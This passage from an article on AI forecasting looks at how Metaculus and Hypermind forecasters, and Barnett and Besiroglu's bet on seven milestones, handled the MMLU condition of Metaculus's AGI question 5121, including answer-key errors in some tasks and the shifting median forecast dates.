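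The forecast did poorly on either reading of "competency". If it means a 90% mean, o1 reached it in September 2024, before the forecast's middle 50% range began. If it also means 75% in every task, no published result had shown a pass by December 2026, three months after that range ended. The second reading fits slightly better with the question still being open in mid-2025, but staff may not have got round to a question with so little activity.

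### Forecasts of the best score

Forecasters have a clearer record on how high MMLU scores would go. In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt launched a contest on Hypermind with forecasts for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MMLU was one of four datasets in the contest, each with a $5,000 prize pool.

The first result, 67.5%, was about ten percentage points above the crowd's estimate. The miss may have been partly due to Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a forecast could be. Eli Lifland, one of the participants, later estimated a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the result if the software had allowed a wider range.

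Metaculus copied the contest's MMLU question in July 2022 as question 11676, *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022). Steinhardt published his own forecast that month. He thought Hypermind's new median for 2023 was too low because he estimated that combining two existing methods would already score 74.2%.

| Date forecast | Who forecast it, and when | Median or point estimate | Best published score |
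|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Hypermind, summer 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| June 2023 | Hypermind, July 2022 | 72.5% | 86.4% (GPT-4) |
| June 2024 | Metaculus, August 2023 | 90.2% | At least 90.04% (Gemini Ultra) |

GPT-4's score was again far outside Hypermind's range, but it was at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. A year later, the Metaculus median for 2024 was very close to Gemini Ultra's score. People who forecast MMLU scores on Metaculus therefore expected something like the mean requirement to be met by mid-2024, well before the median date on question 5276. If competency includes a minimum score on each task, the two questions ask about different things, which might explain the difference in timing.

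The Metaculus page for question 11676 shows a median forecast of 86.6% and a result of 86.4%. The close match is weaker evidence of forecasting skill because OpenAI had published GPT-4's score in March 2023, three months before the deadline.

Metaculus settled this question by accepting OpenAI's own headline score of 86.4%. Under the rules, which Metaculus took over from Hypermind, a score could come from a published paper or an official company announcement, and the model didn't have to be public. The rules excluded models trained specifically on MMLU data but didn't specify how to prompt the model.

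Staff have thus relied on a developer's figure for MMLU at least once. If they did the same for question 5121, o1's published scores would satisfy the mean requirement. It would be harder to tell from an overall score whether a model met the older wording.

### Barnett's bet on every task

In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong gave a greater than 30% chance that dangerously capable AI was three to seven years away, and called on leaders of the effective altruism movement to sound the alarm. Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, another researcher who studies AI progress, thought this was greatly overstated. They offered to bet up to $1,000 against it in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*.

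The bet was that no more than one of seven milestones would happen by a set date. Besides MMLU, the milestones involved a dataset of mathematics problems, the APPS dataset, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a very expensive training run, a robot that could wash dishes, and Tesla's self-driving cars.

Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against their $500 on the deadline of 1 January 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500 on the later deadline of 1 January 2030.

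The MMLU milestone required a public document showing that a model, or several models working together, had scored more than 80.0% on every task. This was stricter than the per-task floor in question 5121. Barnett and Besiroglu also excluded results where the testers broke the original paper's rules or test questions had been in the training data. Question 5121 has no such exclusions for MMLU.

Nobody involved seems to have known how hard the milestone was. The answer key for college chemistry has 21 wrong answers, so a model that always answers correctly scores at most 79% on that task. It could pass only by matching some of the wrong answers, and the bet didn't allow it to do that from memory.

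Barnett came to think the milestone was too easy. In a retrospective comment, he wrote that the trend pointed to more than 90% on MMLU within a few years. He had also believed guessing would score 20%, when it scores 25%, and he now thought that 80% "would not even indicate high competency at any given task". Another commenter disagreed, pointing out that untrained people scored only about 35%.

Barnett's argument was about the average score, and he was right about the trend, as the average passed 90% within two years of the bet. But the milestone depended on the score for the worst task.

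When the bets began, he thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but he considered the odds good enough to take it. After Google's Minerva model did unexpectedly well on the mathematics dataset in June 2022, he put his chance of winning at about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 one, and by November he expected to lose.

He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. He didn't believe he had lost yet, but he thought a win would probably rest on a technicality, and he preferred to settle straight away. He had also said he didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory early. Besiroglu didn't concede until 23 December 2023, and both men paid.

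Neither concession meant that a model had reached the MMLU milestone. One commenter on Barnett's announcement argued that GPT-4 probably had. Someone who appears to be Barnett replied that he doubted a model averaging 86.4% had scored above 80% in all 57 tasks. In the comments on the original bet, someone who also appears to be Barnett asked whether OpenAI had published GPT-4's score in each task.

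The doubt was justified, because GPT-4 fell well short of 80% in college chemistry and virology on HELM.

Still, people tend to remember the bet as if the milestone had been met. About three years after the original dispute, a LessWrong commenter wrote that all the benchmark and mathematics parts of the bet had been met and only the two "real world" ones were left. No published result supports this for MMLU.

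If the comments about GPT-4 are Barnett's, they suggest how he would approach the older wording of question 5121 as a member of its committee. He was ready to pay out on a bet he expected to lose, but he wouldn't treat a high average as proof of a high score on every task.

### What keeps question 5121 open

Most discussion of the four conditions treats MMLU as one of the easier ones. In February 2025, a forecasting blogger wrote that AI seemed furthest from meeting the robotics and APPS conditions, and that robotics was more likely to be met last. The blogger compared GPT-4o's 88.7% on MMLU with the 22% that a system using GPT-4 had scored on APPS, and guessed that o3 would exceed 50% on APPS. The blogger used GPT-4o's average MMLU score, although the criteria at the time still included a minimum score for each task.

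*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, also points to robotics. It describes the criteria as too strict in this respect, because robotics lags behind other AI and a system might do remote office work before it could build the car. It also describes them as too lax, since they don't test whether a system can carry out long projects or come up with new scientific ideas.

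The Turing test could also be an obstacle. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter pointed out that a judge could identify any mainstream chatbot by asking how to make chemical weapons, because it would refuse with a lecture. A more capable model might fail the same way unless its developers built a version specifically to pass as a person.

Several people on that forum doubted that forecasters were following the criteria. One argued that the criteria of Metaculus's two AGI questions (the second asks about a "weakly general" system) don't match what most people mean by AGI, and that users might be forecasting their own idea of it. Another replied that forecasters on a site like Metaculus ought to read the rules, and took the early dates as a sign that many didn't. But a third expected forecasters to give the exact wording quite a bit of weight.

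The question's page offers some support for the doubters. Metaculus lets users list "key factors" that might affect a forecast, and Longterm Wiki's February 2026 copy of the page shows eight. They include a Chinese war with Taiwan, strong regulation, a funding collapse and export controls on chips. None mentions MMLU, APPS, a robot or the Turing test. Forecasters could have read the criteria closely and still listed such factors, since a war would delay work on all four conditions. Still, it is a little odd that no one listed progress on the model car.

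### What the forecast dates can show

The median for question 5121 was about 50 years away in 2020, according to 80,000 Hours. It has since moved much closer, though not steadily:

| Date of the forecast | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 4 April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | |
| April 2026 | June 2032 | |
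| Between mid-May and December 2026 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Early December 2026 | 15 April 2030 | |

The early 2025 forecast comes from Metaculus, as does the one with a median in November 2030. Longterm Wiki preserved the March 2026 figure.

These dates are very weak evidence of whether forecasters think the MMLU condition has been met. A general AI system must meet all four conditions, including the MMLU one. So if forecasters take the criteria literally and see a 50% chance of such a system by April 2030, they must see at least a 50% chance that a system meets the MMLU condition by then. They could also be 99% sure of it, or think that a model has already met it.

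In early 2025, however, that minimum of 50% still applied to the older wording. Forecasters were in effect giving at least even odds that some system would score 75% in every task by April 2030, including virology, where the answer key makes an honest pass very unlikely. Probably few of them had thought about virology. A less likely explanation is that they expected the admins to accept a developer's confident statement without asking for all 57 scores.

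The MMLU condition doesn't explain the changes in the median forecast over time either. Between early 2025 and late February 2026, the median moved three years later. By the end of that period, Metaculus had dropped the per-task floor, which made the condition easier to meet and should, if anything, have moved the median earlier. The median then moved three years earlier by December 2026, with no known change to the MMLU wording.

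The companion question on weakly general AI, which doesn't require a system to physically build anything, gives a slightly better hint about the bottleneck. Its median was 3 September 2027 on the same page where Metaculus put question 5121 at November 2030. The gap of about three years would make sense if forecasters see robotics as the main obstacle, although the two questions differ in other ways.
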